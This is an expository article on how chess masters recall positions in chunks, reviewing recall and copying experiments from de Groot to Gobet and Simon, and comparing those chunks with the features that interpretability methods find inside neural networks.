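# Chess expertise, recall in chunks, and the features found inside neural networks

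## What are chess chunks, and what are features in a neural network?

A chess master who looks at a position from a real game for five seconds can rebuild most of it from memory on an empty board, while a beginner given the same time puts back only a few pieces. Psychologists call this exercise a recall task. Their standard explanation of the gap is that the master has learned many thousands of familiar groups of pieces over years of practice and recognises several of them at a glance, instead of remembering the pieces one by one. A *chunk* is a group of pieces that a player stores in long-term memory and recognises as one unit.

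Artificial neural networks also get their skill from large numbers of examples, not from knowledge that a programmer writes in by hand. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work on the inside, have developed methods that find reusable units in a network's activity, usually called *features*. Some of these researchers have compared features with the chunks of human experts. Chess is a natural place to test the comparison because people and networks both play it well, and on the same board. Whether the methods find something like a chess master's chunks depends largely on what "chunk" and "feature" mean, and neither word has a settled definition.

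### Memory, and how grouping stretches it

Short-term memory keeps a small amount of information available for some seconds, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. Long-term memory is the large store of knowledge and past events that can last a lifetime. Many psychologists prefer the term *working memory*, by which they usually mean short-term memory plus the processes that manipulate what it holds.

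In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George A. Miller reported evidence that short-term memory is limited by the number of items it holds, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each item carries. Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a binary digit carries one bit and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If short-term memory held a fixed number of bits, people should be able to repeat back ten times as many binary digits as words. In the experiment Miller reported, they managed about nine binary digits and about five words.

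People can get around a limit of that sort by putting more into each item. For example, the string 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, twice what most people can repeat. If we split it into threes (101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110) and name each of the eight possible triples with a digit from 0 to 7, the string becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6. Six digits are easy to remember, and anyone who knows the code can turn them back into the original eighteen. A researcher named Sidney Smith practiced such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who had studied a code for only five or ten minutes also improved, though by less than expected from the arithmetic. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to become almost automatic, or the person will still be working on one group when the next arrives.

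The same arithmetic applies to a chessboard. Suppose short-term memory has five slots. A beginner who uses each slot for one piece remembers five pieces. A master who fills each slot with a familiar group of four remembers twenty, which is most of the pieces in a typical middlegame. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) used game positions with 22 to 28 pieces. Herbert Simon and William Chase, whose 1973 experiment brought chunks into the study of chess, proposed that masters have the same short-term memory capacity as beginners but store larger chunks in it.

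Later research has cast doubt on the number seven. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites a later estimate of about four chunks by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, with the string 911 007 101 123 as an example. The string has twelve digits but forms only four groups for someone who knows the emergency number and James Bond's number. The count also varies with the material, from about eight for digits to one or two for drawings of shaded cubes. When experimenters stop people from silently repeating the items, recall settles at around three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. These findings don't undermine the explanation of the master's recall, which requires only a small limit that is about the same for everyone.

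A bigger problem is that "chunk" has meant several things. *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) separates deliberate chunking, where a person consciously applies a scheme as Smith did, from automatic chunking, which happens unintentionally as someone becomes familiar with a field. Chess chunks are the automatic kind. On this account, short-term memory holds a pointer to a chunk in long-term memory rather than the pieces themselves, and the player follows the pointer to retrieve the pieces. Smith could write down his code, but a master cannot list chunks that formed unintentionally, so experimenters have to infer them from behaviour such as pauses during recall. Gobet and colleagues define a chunk as a set of elements strongly associated with one another and weakly associated with the elements of other chunks. They also warn that researchers who use the word often have different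 structures and mechanisms in mind, and this warning matters even more when the word is applied to machines as well as people.

### Some chess vocabulary

A few chess terms recur in the research. A *pawn chain* is a diagonal line of pawns of one colour, each protecting the next. A *castled king* has moved two squares towards a rook, which in the same move goes to the king's other side, and the king ends up near a corner. When White castles to the right, the usual result is a king on g1, a rook on f1 and three pawns in front of them on f2, g2 and h2. (The letters name the columns of the board and the numbers its rows.) Those five pieces stand on those squares in a huge number of games, which makes them a good candidate for a chunk.

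A *fork* is an attack by one piece on two or more enemy pieces at once. A *pin* holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. Forks and pins can occur almost anywhere on the board, between many combinations of pieces. A fork is defined by the relation between the pieces, and a memory for pieces on particular squares would not capture that relation in general.

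Chess organisations measure playing strength with the *Elo rating*, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. On the scale of the United States Chess Federation, as Gong and colleagues explain, players from 2000 to 2199 rank as experts and those from 2200 upwards as masters. Its ratings generally run 50 to 100 points above those of FIDE, the international federation.

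### Neurons, activations and features

An artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. A network groups neurons into *layers*, and each layer passes its activations to later ones. In a chess network, the inputs encode which piece stands on which square, and the outputs can score the possible moves.

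The weights start out random. Training by *gradient descent* then adjusts them. For a batch of examples, a training program computes the *loss* $L$, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the desired ones. It also computes how the loss would change if each weight $w$ rose slightly, and it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

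where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a great many times. At no point does anyone have to tell the network which groups of pieces are worth recognising, so whatever internal units it ends up with are a matter for discovery.

The obvious place to look is the single neuron. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in a picture. But many respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that in large language models clean neurons seem to be rare. They look for directions instead. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons are a list of a thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of a thousand dimensions. If each property of the input has its own direction $W_i$ in that space, and is present with strength $x_i$, then the layer's activity is the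 sum

$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

A feature here is a direction in a network's activations that some method has picked out and that appears to represent one property of the input. A single neuron is the special case where that direction lies along one axis.

Directions matter because there can be more of them than neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. Storing more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions, is called *superposition*.

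A geometric example shows why it helps for features to be absent most of the time. Five features can be represented in a plane by five spokes of equal length, 72 degrees apart. Each feature is read by measuring how far the activity arrow reaches along its spoke. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own spoke reads 1, the two neighbouring spokes read 0.31, and the two far spokes read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and turning negative numbers into zero, as a ReLU does, leaves only the correct feature. If two features whose spokes are not neighbours are present together, their arrows partly cancel. Each of the two then reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the same subtraction, both present features are lost and only the absent one remains. Overlap therefore causes few errors as long as such combinations are rare.

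These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to real ones. They also found "feature" hard to define, and considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, the small auxiliary networks many researchers use to find features. If they are right, the case for looking beyond neurons is weaker than it seemed, at least in terms of sparseness.

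### What in a network could correspond to a chunk?

At least three things in a neural network could correspond to a chunk, and the castled king helps distinguish them. The simplest candidate is a single feature, meaning one direction that becomes active whenever the king, rook and three pawns stand in their usual places.

A *feature group* would represent the same formation with several features, perhaps one for the king's position, one for the rook's and one for the row of pawns. These features either tend to be active together or have been grouped by a researcher according to meaning. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, group features this way by hand when they draw diagrams of a chess network's computations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, a 2026 study of language models, found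 that features with related meanings reuse the same combinations of neurons, which is some evidence of structure among features that researchers did not impose.

The remaining candidate is a pattern of activity over a subset of neurons, rather than a feature direction. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for patterns that recur whenever the same thing appears in the input. For the castled king, a set of neurons would each return to roughly the same value every time the formation is on the board. They call such a pattern a chunk, but *population chunk* is a safer name because it distinguishes the pattern from anything in a player's memory.

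All three differ from a chess chunk because a chunk groups parts of the input, and a feature need not group anything. One can ask whether the pawn on h2 belongs to a chunk, and a player who has recognised the chunk can put its pieces back on their squares. A feature is a direction in the network's own activity, and some inputs make it active, more or less strongly. One feature that Lin and colleagues describe is active on exactly those squares where an enemy knight stands, so it responds to a single piece. Another tends to be active where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate, which depends on several pieces but not on any fixed arrangement of them. A feature may turn out to behave like a chunk, but finding a feature does not by itself show that it does.

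People who relate chunks to AI make different comparisons. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, cite chunking as a reason why people, too, might choose weaker moves in unfamiliar positions. They measure the moves that language models propose and do not examine the models' internals. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, presents chess as a shared domain for comparing human expertise with the representations inside networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines the internals of a chess network, but it draws on the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead, not on chunking.

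Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Atomic Units of X*, use the chess master's chunks as a model for the reusable units of knowledge they think AI systems should have. They doubt that language models already have such units. They think a model rebuilds its approximate concepts in each context, so the concepts lack the lasting identity of a chunk. They argue for this view without measuring it, since their data come from software projects rather than from inside any network.

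Wu and colleagues take the comparison furthest by building a method on it. They expect the activity of a well-trained network to reflect the regularities in its training data, and they propose to divide that activity into recurring patterns, much as people divide up what they see and hear. In this version of the analogy, the researcher is the chess player, the network's activity is the board, and its neurons are the pieces. A population chunk is therefore a group of neurons. Whether it also corresponds to a group of things in the input is a separate question, which they tested on letter sequences and text.

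## What did the recall and copying experiments find?

Wu and colleagues could search for recurring patterns by reading a network's activity directly. Psychologists studying chess players have to infer such patterns from which pieces a player puts on the board, in what order, and after how long a pause.

### De Groot's experiment

Between 1938 and 1943 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths, including two world champions, to think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English version of his 1946 dissertation, de Groot reported that the masters, contrary to his expectation, calculated no further ahead than the others. They considered about as many moves as weaker players did, but the moves they considered were better.

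A large difference did appear when he asked players to recall positions from unfamiliar master games after viewing them for between 2 and 15 seconds. His grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, according to Gobet (1998) in *Expert Memory*. His weakest subject barely reached 50%, though Gobet puts that player's strength at about class A, the rating band just below expert.

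*A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) identifies the four subjects as the grandmaster Max Euwe, de Groot himself, an expert and an average player. The sample was small, but many later experimenters have obtained the same general result. De Groot thought that masters take in a position as a handful of large "complexes" of pieces, but he had no objective way to tell where one complex ended and the next began.

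### Chase and Simon's three players

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, set out to find those boundaries. They tested one master, one class A player and one beginner. They took ten middlegame positions (24 to 26 pieces each) and ten endgame positions (12 to 15 pieces each) from published games, and made eight random positions by shuffling the pieces of real ones.

In the recall task, the player saw the position for five seconds and then had unlimited time to rebuild it. If the player made mistakes, the experimenters cleared the board and showed the same position for another five seconds, repeating this until the player got it right. In the copy task, the position stayed in view on a second board to the player's left, and the player could look at it as often as necessary. A video camera recorded each glance and each piece the player placed.

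After the first five-second look at a middlegame position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. In endgames the scores were closer, at about eight, seven and four, which Chase and Simon attributed to endgames having less structure. On random positions, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and playing strength made no difference. Later experiments with more players found a small advantage for masters on random positions.

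The master's advantage was also limited to the first look. On each of the next few looks he added about four pieces, while the other two players added five or six. This suggests that the master had no general gift for memorising boards, though it doesn't show that the others learned faster, since they had more pieces left to find.

Sixteen pieces out of 25 is well below the 23 or 24 that de Groot's best players recalled. The master blamed the positions. Some came from games between weaker players and looked "unreasonable" to him, and others were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tested all three players on nine more positions from master games, none in mid-exchange. The scores rose from 62% to 81% for the master, from 34% to 49% for the class A player, and from 18% to 33% for the beginner.

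The master recognised four of these nine positions, each within a second. He scored 83% on those four and 79% on the other five. The comparison is rough with so few positions, but it counts against the idea that masters do well because they have memorised whole games.

### From pauses to chunks

Chase and Simon assumed that a player doing the copy task takes in one chunk per glance, so they treated the pieces placed between glances as a chunk. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed without looking back. When they did look back, the interval averaged 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the class A player and 3.5 for the beginner.

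Players in the recall task could not glance back at the board, but the intervals between pieces had a similar spread to those in copying, with many short intervals and a long tail of longer ones. Chase and Simon proposed that a long pause in recall marks a new chunk, as a glance does in copying. On their account, a player needs about two seconds to start a new chunk, then places its pieces within a few tenths of a second of each other. They therefore treated any pause of two seconds or more as a boundary between chunks.

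This rule needed a check that did not depend on timing. For every two pieces that a player placed one after the other, Chase and Simon noted which of five relations held between them:

- **attack**: one piece attacks the other;
- **defence**: one piece protects the other;
- **proximity**: the pieces stand on neighbouring squares, diagonals included;
- **same colour**;
- **same type**, such as two pawns or two rooks.

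In a castled king's position, for example, the pawns on f2 and g2 share three relations, because they are neighbours and have the same colour and type. Two neighbouring pawns in a pawn chain share four, since one also defends the other. A white pawn on h2 and a black rook on a8 usually share none.

If the two-second rule picks out real groups, pieces on the same side of a boundary should share many relations, while those on opposite sides should look more like two pieces picked at random. Chase and Simon worked out what random picking would give by listing every possible pair of pieces in 30 positions. The table shows how often some of the combinations occurred in game positions, for the three players together.

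| Relation between one piece and the next | Copy task, same glance | Recall task, under 2 s | Copy task, new glance | Recall task, over 2 s | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 3% | 3% | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| Same colour only | 9% | 9% | 28% | 22% | 26% |
| Neighbours of the same colour, one defending the other | 15% | 20% | 11% | 19% | 5% |
| Pawns side by side | 16% | 22% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
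| Pawns in a chain | 23% | 18% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Almost a third of all pairs on the board are unrelated pieces, but players hardly ever placed two such pieces in quick succession. After a long pause or a new glance, most kinds of pair were about as common as chance would predict. The exception was neighbouring pieces where one defends the other, which made up 19% of pairs after long pauses, against 5% by chance. Chase and Simon suggest that players look at the half-finished board for hints about what to place next. Pieces on either side of a chunk boundary can therefore still be related.

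They then compared the full patterns by correlating the frequencies of the sixteen possible combinations of relations between conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the frequencies in two conditions rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation near 0 would mean that knowing one set doesn't help predict the other.

| | Recall task, under 2 s | Copy task, new glance | Recall task, over 2 s | Random pairs |
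|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy task, same glance** | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| **Recall task, under 2 s** | | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| **Copy task, new glance** | | | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| **Recall task, over 2 s** | | | | 0.87 |

Quick placements in recall resemble placements within one glance in copying (correlation 0.89), and slow placements in recall resemble those after a new glance (0.91). Correlations between the fast and slow conditions are close to zero. This agreement was not guaranteed, because placements were grouped by glances in copying but by pauses in recall. Moving the boundary between quick and slow placements from 2 to 2.5 seconds made little difference.

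All three players produced nearly the same pattern in these tables. In the recall task, the correlations between one player's frequencies and another's ran from 0.91 to 0.95, and the beginner and master matched as closely as any other pair. A beginner has had little chance to store chess formations but can still see that three white pawns stand in a row, so the tables don't prove that players retrieve stored groups from long-term memory. The relations show that people group pieces, and on what basis. Explaining why the master remembers four times as many pieces as the beginner requires looking at how large the groups are and how many of them each player recalls.

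### Size and number of the chunks

The results on chunk size fit the theory less well than textbook accounts suggest. Chase and Simon had expected a master's chunks to hold four or five pieces each. In the recall task, chunks from middlegame positions averaged 2.5 pieces for the master, 2.1 for the class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. These averages are lowered by counting single pieces as chunks. The differences were clearer in the first chunk recalled, which averaged 3.8, 2.6 and 2.4 pieces respectively. In the copy task, the number of pieces per glance did not increase with skill. The master and the beginner both averaged 2.0 and the class A player 2.8, though the master took in each group faster.

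The theory also predicted that everyone would recall about the same number of chunks, since it assumes that masters and beginners have the same short-term memory capacity. The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middlegame position, the class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. These numbers all lie within Miller's range of seven plus or minus two, but they rise with skill. The master's chunks were about a third larger than the beginner's, and he recalled about 45% more of them. On these figures, the number of chunks contributed at least as much to his advantage as their size did.

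Chase and Simon reported this and offered two explanations. The master may organise chunks into some larger structure, so that remembering one helps him remember the next. Or he may have worked out where some of the pieces belonged instead of remembering them. Players typically began by placing the groups they were sure of, then slowed down and added pieces one at a time where such pieces usually stand. Chase and Simon tried to exclude this second phase by cutting off each record at a pause of ten seconds or more followed mostly by errors, or at a series of five-second pauses with errors. But a master's guesses are often right, so some of his would have remained in the records.

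Chase and Simon cite de Groot's finding that a person can score above 44% by guessing a typical position from master play. That is more than the class A player scored on the original middlegame positions, and not far below the 50% of de Groot's weakest subject. A raw percentage therefore reflects both memory of the position and knowledge of what chess positions look like. The master's 81% is too high for guessing to explain, and Gobet reports that de Groot later ruled out general knowledge of where pieces tend to stand as the source of masters' superiority. For scores in the middle of the range, though, it is hard to tell how much the player saw and how much they filled in.

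### What the master's chunks contained

Chase and Simon also found 77 chunks of two or more pieces in the master's first attempts at the five middlegame positions and the nine later ones. Sixty fitted at least one of three types: pawn chains, castled-king positions, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

Pawn chains were the most common formation, appearing in 47 of the chunks, sometimes with a supporting or blocking piece nearby. Other common chunks consisted of back-row pieces, often still on their starting squares. Others joined two rooks that protected each other, or a queen with one or two rooks. Any club player would know these formations. The figure of 60 out of 77 should be treated with some caution, because the categories are broad, particularly the clusters of one colour, and Chase and Simon did the sorting themselves.

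Players rarely placed an attacking piece and its target one after the other unless the two stood on neighbouring squares. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks from the 14 positions and checked whether the master had grouped the attackers. In 11 cases, at least two attacking pieces belonged to the same chunk, such as a queen and rook attacking the enemy king. The pieces under attack seldom appeared in that chunk. So the master seems to have grouped some pieces by a shared purpose, which the five relations do not measure.

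Chase and Simon inferred from these results that the master needed to know only a modest number of variations on about half a dozen types of formation. The figure of 50,000 chunks often cited with their work comes from a computer simulation, and nobody counted close to that many in a player.

### Larger chunks on a computer screen

The earlier experiments tested only one master, who was out of practice, and that is a weak basis for a theory of expertise. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated both tasks with 26 players: five masters, nine experts and twelve class A players. They also replaced the wooden board with a computer screen. For every piece, the player had to click on it in a menu and then click on a square. In the copy task, only one of the two boards was visible at a time, so players had to click each time they looked back.

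Recall again rose steeply with skill, from 32% for class A players to 57% for experts and 92% for masters. When copying game positions, masters looked back at the original 2.5 times on average and class A players 7.2 times. After Gobet and Simon subtracted the time spent moving the mouse, about 80% of the intervals between placing pieces within a single glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1% of the intervals that included a look back.

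They concluded that the two-second boundary is robust. It does seem a reasonable place to cut, but their figures show a gradual decline there rather than a sudden drop. Successive pieces shared an average of 3.1 relations at the shortest intervals, 1.9 at around two seconds, and 1.4 beyond four. They also defined chunks without timing, by joining successive pieces that shared at least two relations. For the recall of game positions, this agreed with the two-second rule in 74% of cases. However, because both rules put most pairs inside a chunk, they would agree about 64% of the time by chance.

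In the 1973 experiment, the master's largest chunk in a game position was typically five pieces. In Gobet and Simon's recall task, the masters' largest chunks averaged 16.8 pieces, and a few players rebuilt everything they remembered in one unbroken run. Masters and class A players differed by less than one in the number of chunks they recalled. This fits the original theory better than the 1973 data did, but the chunks were so large that Gobet and Simon argued for a larger kind of unit, the template.

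Their main explanation for the difference is that a hand can hold only a few pieces. With real pieces, players often scooped up several at once. A player with a large chunk in mind had to stop and reach for more, and the stop would count as a boundary under the two-second rule. On a screen, every piece takes the same small effort to place, so nothing interrupts a long run.

The two experiments had used different people, so Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested the same twelve players on both kinds of board. The four masters' largest recalled chunks averaged 14.8 pieces on the screen and 7.5 with real pieces. Accuracy did not depend on the type of board, so the players apparently remembered the same amount and only reproduced it differently. Players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position on the screen, while the masters recalled 4.5 with real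 pieces.

Gobet and Clarkson left single pieces out of these counts because they are often guesses. By the same method, the 1973 master had 77 chunks in 14 positions, or 5.5 per position. Part of the difference between the old count of almost eight and the new count of less than three therefore comes from how single pieces were counted.

The hand explanation is plausible, but a footnote in Chase and Simon's paper gives one reason to doubt it. They had also run the experiment with players naming the pieces aloud or writing them on a diagram, "without altering the results". If the hand had been cutting chunks short, those versions should have produced longer ones. The footnote gives no chunk sizes, so this is only weak evidence.

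The screen may also join groups that are separate in memory. A player can think of the next group while moving the mouse, and subtracting the mouse time would then hide the pause. Gobet and Simon argued that this would even out the intervals and destroy the chunks. But if the evened-out intervals all fell below two seconds, the two-second rule would merge the chunks instead. Gobet and Clarkson's novices placed only about eight pieces per game position, many of them wrongly, yet their largest chunk on the screen averaged 6.3 pieces. Novices can't have stored many six-piece chess formations, so the rule must sometimes join pieces that do not form a stored chunk.

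Gobet and Clarkson found better evidence by analysing short glances in the copy task, which leave little time to learn new groups. When players had looked at the original for less than three seconds, 67% of the masters' chunks contained four or more pieces, compared with 41% for the middle group and 12% for the novices. Chunk size grew with viewing time for longer glances but not for short ones, as one would expect if players were building new groups during the longer glances. Masters therefore seem to know larger groups before they start the task, even if 15 pieces overstates the usual size.

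Other methods don't use timing. Gong and colleagues showed players the same position several times and counted pieces as a chunk if the player recalled them consecutively on both the first and second attempts. In one example, a player recalled the same six pieces together twice, while the two-second rule split them into three chunks. Among the 25 rated players in their study, stronger players' largest chunks tended to be bigger. A weakness of this method is that a player might repeat a grouping they made up a minute earlier.

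Gobet and Simon describe an experiment in which Peter Frey and Peter Adesman grouped the pieces for the players, building up a position over six slides by adding about four related pieces every two seconds. Players remembered the position better this way than when they saw all of it for the full twelve seconds. If chunks were only a by-product of how people put pieces back, changing how the pieces were shown should not have helped.

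### Practice or a good memory?

People with exceptional memories might be more likely to take up chess or to become good at it, in which case the recall results would be weak evidence about the effects of practice. In 1978, the psychologist Michelene Chi tested this by comparing ten-year-olds who were experienced tournament players with adults who had played chess as children and then given it up. This separated chess knowledge from age, which normally goes with better memory.

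Chi (1990) reports in *Memory development* that the children recalled 9.3 chess pieces on average and the adults 5.9. The adults did better with strings of digits, remembering 7.8 to the children's 6.1, and both digit scores were normal for their ages. The children therefore had no general advantage in memory, so their better recall of chess pieces must have come from something specific to chess.

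The digit test did not measure memory for visual patterns, so the tournament children could still have had a special talent for remembering them. The random positions make this unlikely, because a talent for remembering where things are should have helped Chase and Simon's master with those positions too. Chi's result also doesn't show what form the children's knowledge took, since it would be the same whether they had stored small groups of pieces, whole types of position, or general ideas about how pieces work together.

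## What do scrambled and altered positions show about what experts store?

Experimenters can study what form a player's chess knowledge takes if they alter the positions. If they remove one kind of structure from the board and the expert's advantage disappears, the expert was probably relying on that structure. The most drastic alteration is to scatter the pieces at random.

### The textbook result and its correction

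For years, psychology textbooks reported that experts lose their memory advantage on random material. The claim rested on Chase and Simon's study of three players and on an unpublished Dutch experiment. *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (Simon and Gobet, 2000) traces the Dutch experiment to a footnote in a 1968 thesis. In Chase and Simon's data, the master did slightly worse than the others on random positions, placing about 2 pieces correctly while the beginner placed about 3. But Chase and Simon's own theory implied that the master should do better, because someone who has stored many chunks should sometimes recognise one that appears by chance.

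Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had shown players random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and Chase and Simon's experiment was the exception. If skill made no difference and each result were a coin toss, a score of 12 or more out of 13 would have a probability of

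$$\frac{13+1}{2^{13}} \approx 0.0017$$

Only two of the experiments had found a statistically significant difference on their own, because most had few players and the effect is small. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recall about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a game position. According to Gobet, masters in the pooled results placed an average of 5.5 pieces from random positions, and the weakest players placed 2.6. At least one textbook now includes this result. A figure in Macmillan's *Chess memory* plots recall of both kinds of position against skill, using the averages from 13 experiments.

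*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) looked beyond chess. It combined 28 samples, with 903 people, who tried to recall material such as shuffled chess positions, computer programs with their lines in random order, and random notes on a musical stave. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this lowered the correlation to 0.29. These correlations imply that expertise accounts for between 8% and 17% of the variation in people's scores. Experts did better in 49 of a larger set of 55 experiments, some of which reported only which group did better.

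The count of 49 is not corrected for unpublished results, but in chess, selective publication seems unlikely to have created the whole effect. Experimenters mostly used random positions as a control and expected no difference on them, so they had little reason to hold back a study that found none.

The advantage was largest in music (0.69), followed by games (0.42) and programming (0.36). For sports and for a mixed group of other fields, with three samples each, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. However, several of the music experiments used only five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, which leaves much less room for disorder than 25 chess pieces on 64 squares. Some programmers had as long as ten minutes to study the material, which is plenty of time to learn new groups, so their results are weaker evidence about quick recognition than the chess results.

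### Why a small advantage matters

We can estimate how often familiar formations survive scrambling. Suppose a random position contains six white pawns. The chance that two of them land on f2 and g2 is

$$\frac{6}{64}\times\frac{5}{63}\approx\frac{1}{134}$$

On a random board, the chance of pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is about 1 in 2,100. Adding the king on g1 and one of the two rooks on f1, to complete the castled formation, makes it about 1 in 3.8 million. Large chunks therefore almost never survive scrambling, but small ones sometimes do. A player who knew 300 pairs, each as likely as pawns on f2 and g2, would find about two of them on an average random board, while a player who knew 50 would usually find none. Knowing many small patterns should therefore give a small advantage, as Gobet and Simon's computer simulation of chunk learning also predicted.

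The psychologist Dennis Holding argued instead that masters remember a position as a variation on types they already know. Some researchers think that experts take in the whole board at once rather than breaking it into parts. Scattering the pieces leaves neither a known type of position nor a meaningful whole, so a theory that relies only on these ideas predicts no advantage for experts.

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts build structures in long-term memory where they can quickly file new information. On a literal reading of their account, a chess master has a mental board with a place for each of the 64 squares. Masters should then remember scattered pieces as easily as any others, and recall far more than 5.5 out of 25. Gobet also considers a looser reading, in which masters file whole patterns instead of single pieces. This reading avoids the problem, but mainly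 because it relies on recognizing familiar patterns, as the chunking theory does.

Masters' advantage in recalling random positions is small enough that something other than chunks might produce it, such as more guessing. But masters showed no sign of guessing more in one of Gobet and Simon's experiments with random positions. They put an average of 2.4 pieces on wrong squares, compared with 5.5 for experts and 3.9 for class A players, though these differences were not statistically significant.

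Masters might also know the empty board better than novices do. They are better at judging whether a named square, such as e4, is light or dark. A master who knows that a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart could use that link to remember any two pieces on those squares. Gobet and Simon accept that this may contribute. Such knowledge would still come from chess, but it would be about squares rather than familiar groups of pieces.

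### Mirror images and rearranged boards

Random positions remove almost every kind of structure, whereas reflecting a game position moves the pieces to different squares but preserves every attack and defence. In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) used reflections to test Holding's suggestion that a chunk might record only how its pieces relate to one another, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn protects. One chunk could then represent the same formation in either colour and anywhere on the board, so a master would need about 2,500 chunks instead of the often quoted 50,000.

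Five masters, eleven experts and nine class A players saw positions of about 25 pieces for five seconds each. Some positions came unchanged from games. In others, Gobet and Simon swapped the two sides, so that White's castled king on g1 became Black's on g8. In a third set they swapped left and right, so that a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 became a king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2. The remaining positions had both changes. When questioned afterwards, no player seemed to have recognised what the experimenters had done.

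Exchanging the two sides made no reliable difference to recall, but exchanging left and right did. The table gives the percentage of pieces that players placed correctly.

| | Masters | Experts | Class A players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right as in the game | 77.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% |
| Left and right exchanged | 62.9% | 38.6% | 27.5% |

Masters' recall fell by the most percentage points, and Gobet and Simon had predicted that the loss would grow with skill. But players at every level lost about a fifth of what they normally recalled.

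If chunks recorded only the relations between pieces, they should have worked equally well on the reflected boards. They worked less well, probably because the reflected formations are rarer in real games. The king starts to the right of centre from White's side, and players usually castle in that direction. The result suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares.

The evidence that chunks also record colour is weaker. Gobet and Simon conclude that they do, but their players recalled positions about equally well with the sides exchanged. This result could still fit colour-specific chunks, because Black castles on the same side as White, so players have had the chance to learn most formations in both colours. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the experiment could hardly have shown whether chunks record colour.

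Gobet and Simon point out another drawback of reflection. It changes direction as well as location, so a pawn to the left of a bishop ends up on its right. They describe experiments that avoid this problem, in which the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma cut positions into quarters and swapped two of them without rotating them. Players remembered the unmoved quarters well but the moved ones even worse than random positions. Some players may have ignored the moved quarters because they looked odd, with white pieces deep in Black's half of the board.

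Saariluoma then built hybrid positions from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these about as well as real positions. This is hard to explain if masters mainly recognise the type of the whole position, since a hybrid doesn't belong to one type, but we would expect it if players recognise local groups of pieces on familiar squares.

Gobet's *Mental Imagery and Chunks* reports an experiment in which 36 players saw pieces shifted half a square, onto the corners between squares. Recall was much poorer than with pieces in their usual places, even though the pieces kept their arrangement relative to one another.

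Still, masters placed 63% of the pieces correctly on the left-right reflections, far more than anyone manages on random boards. Many formations occur on both sides of the board, and Gobet and Simon allow that players may also remember some relations independently of location. Their experiment counts against the extreme view that chunks record only relations. They add that a specific pattern can suggest a general idea, and that several different patterns might all suggest an attack on the king, for example.

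### Do experts recognise chunks, or exploit the rules of the domain?

In 1998, Kim Vicente and J. H. Wang argued that theories of expert memory should start with the material rather than the mind. Under their *constraint attunement hypothesis*, experts remember more than novices when the material obeys constraints relevant to the domain's goals and the experts attend to those constraints. The more constrained the material is, the larger their advantage can be. Completely random material has no constraints, so experts should have no advantage on it.

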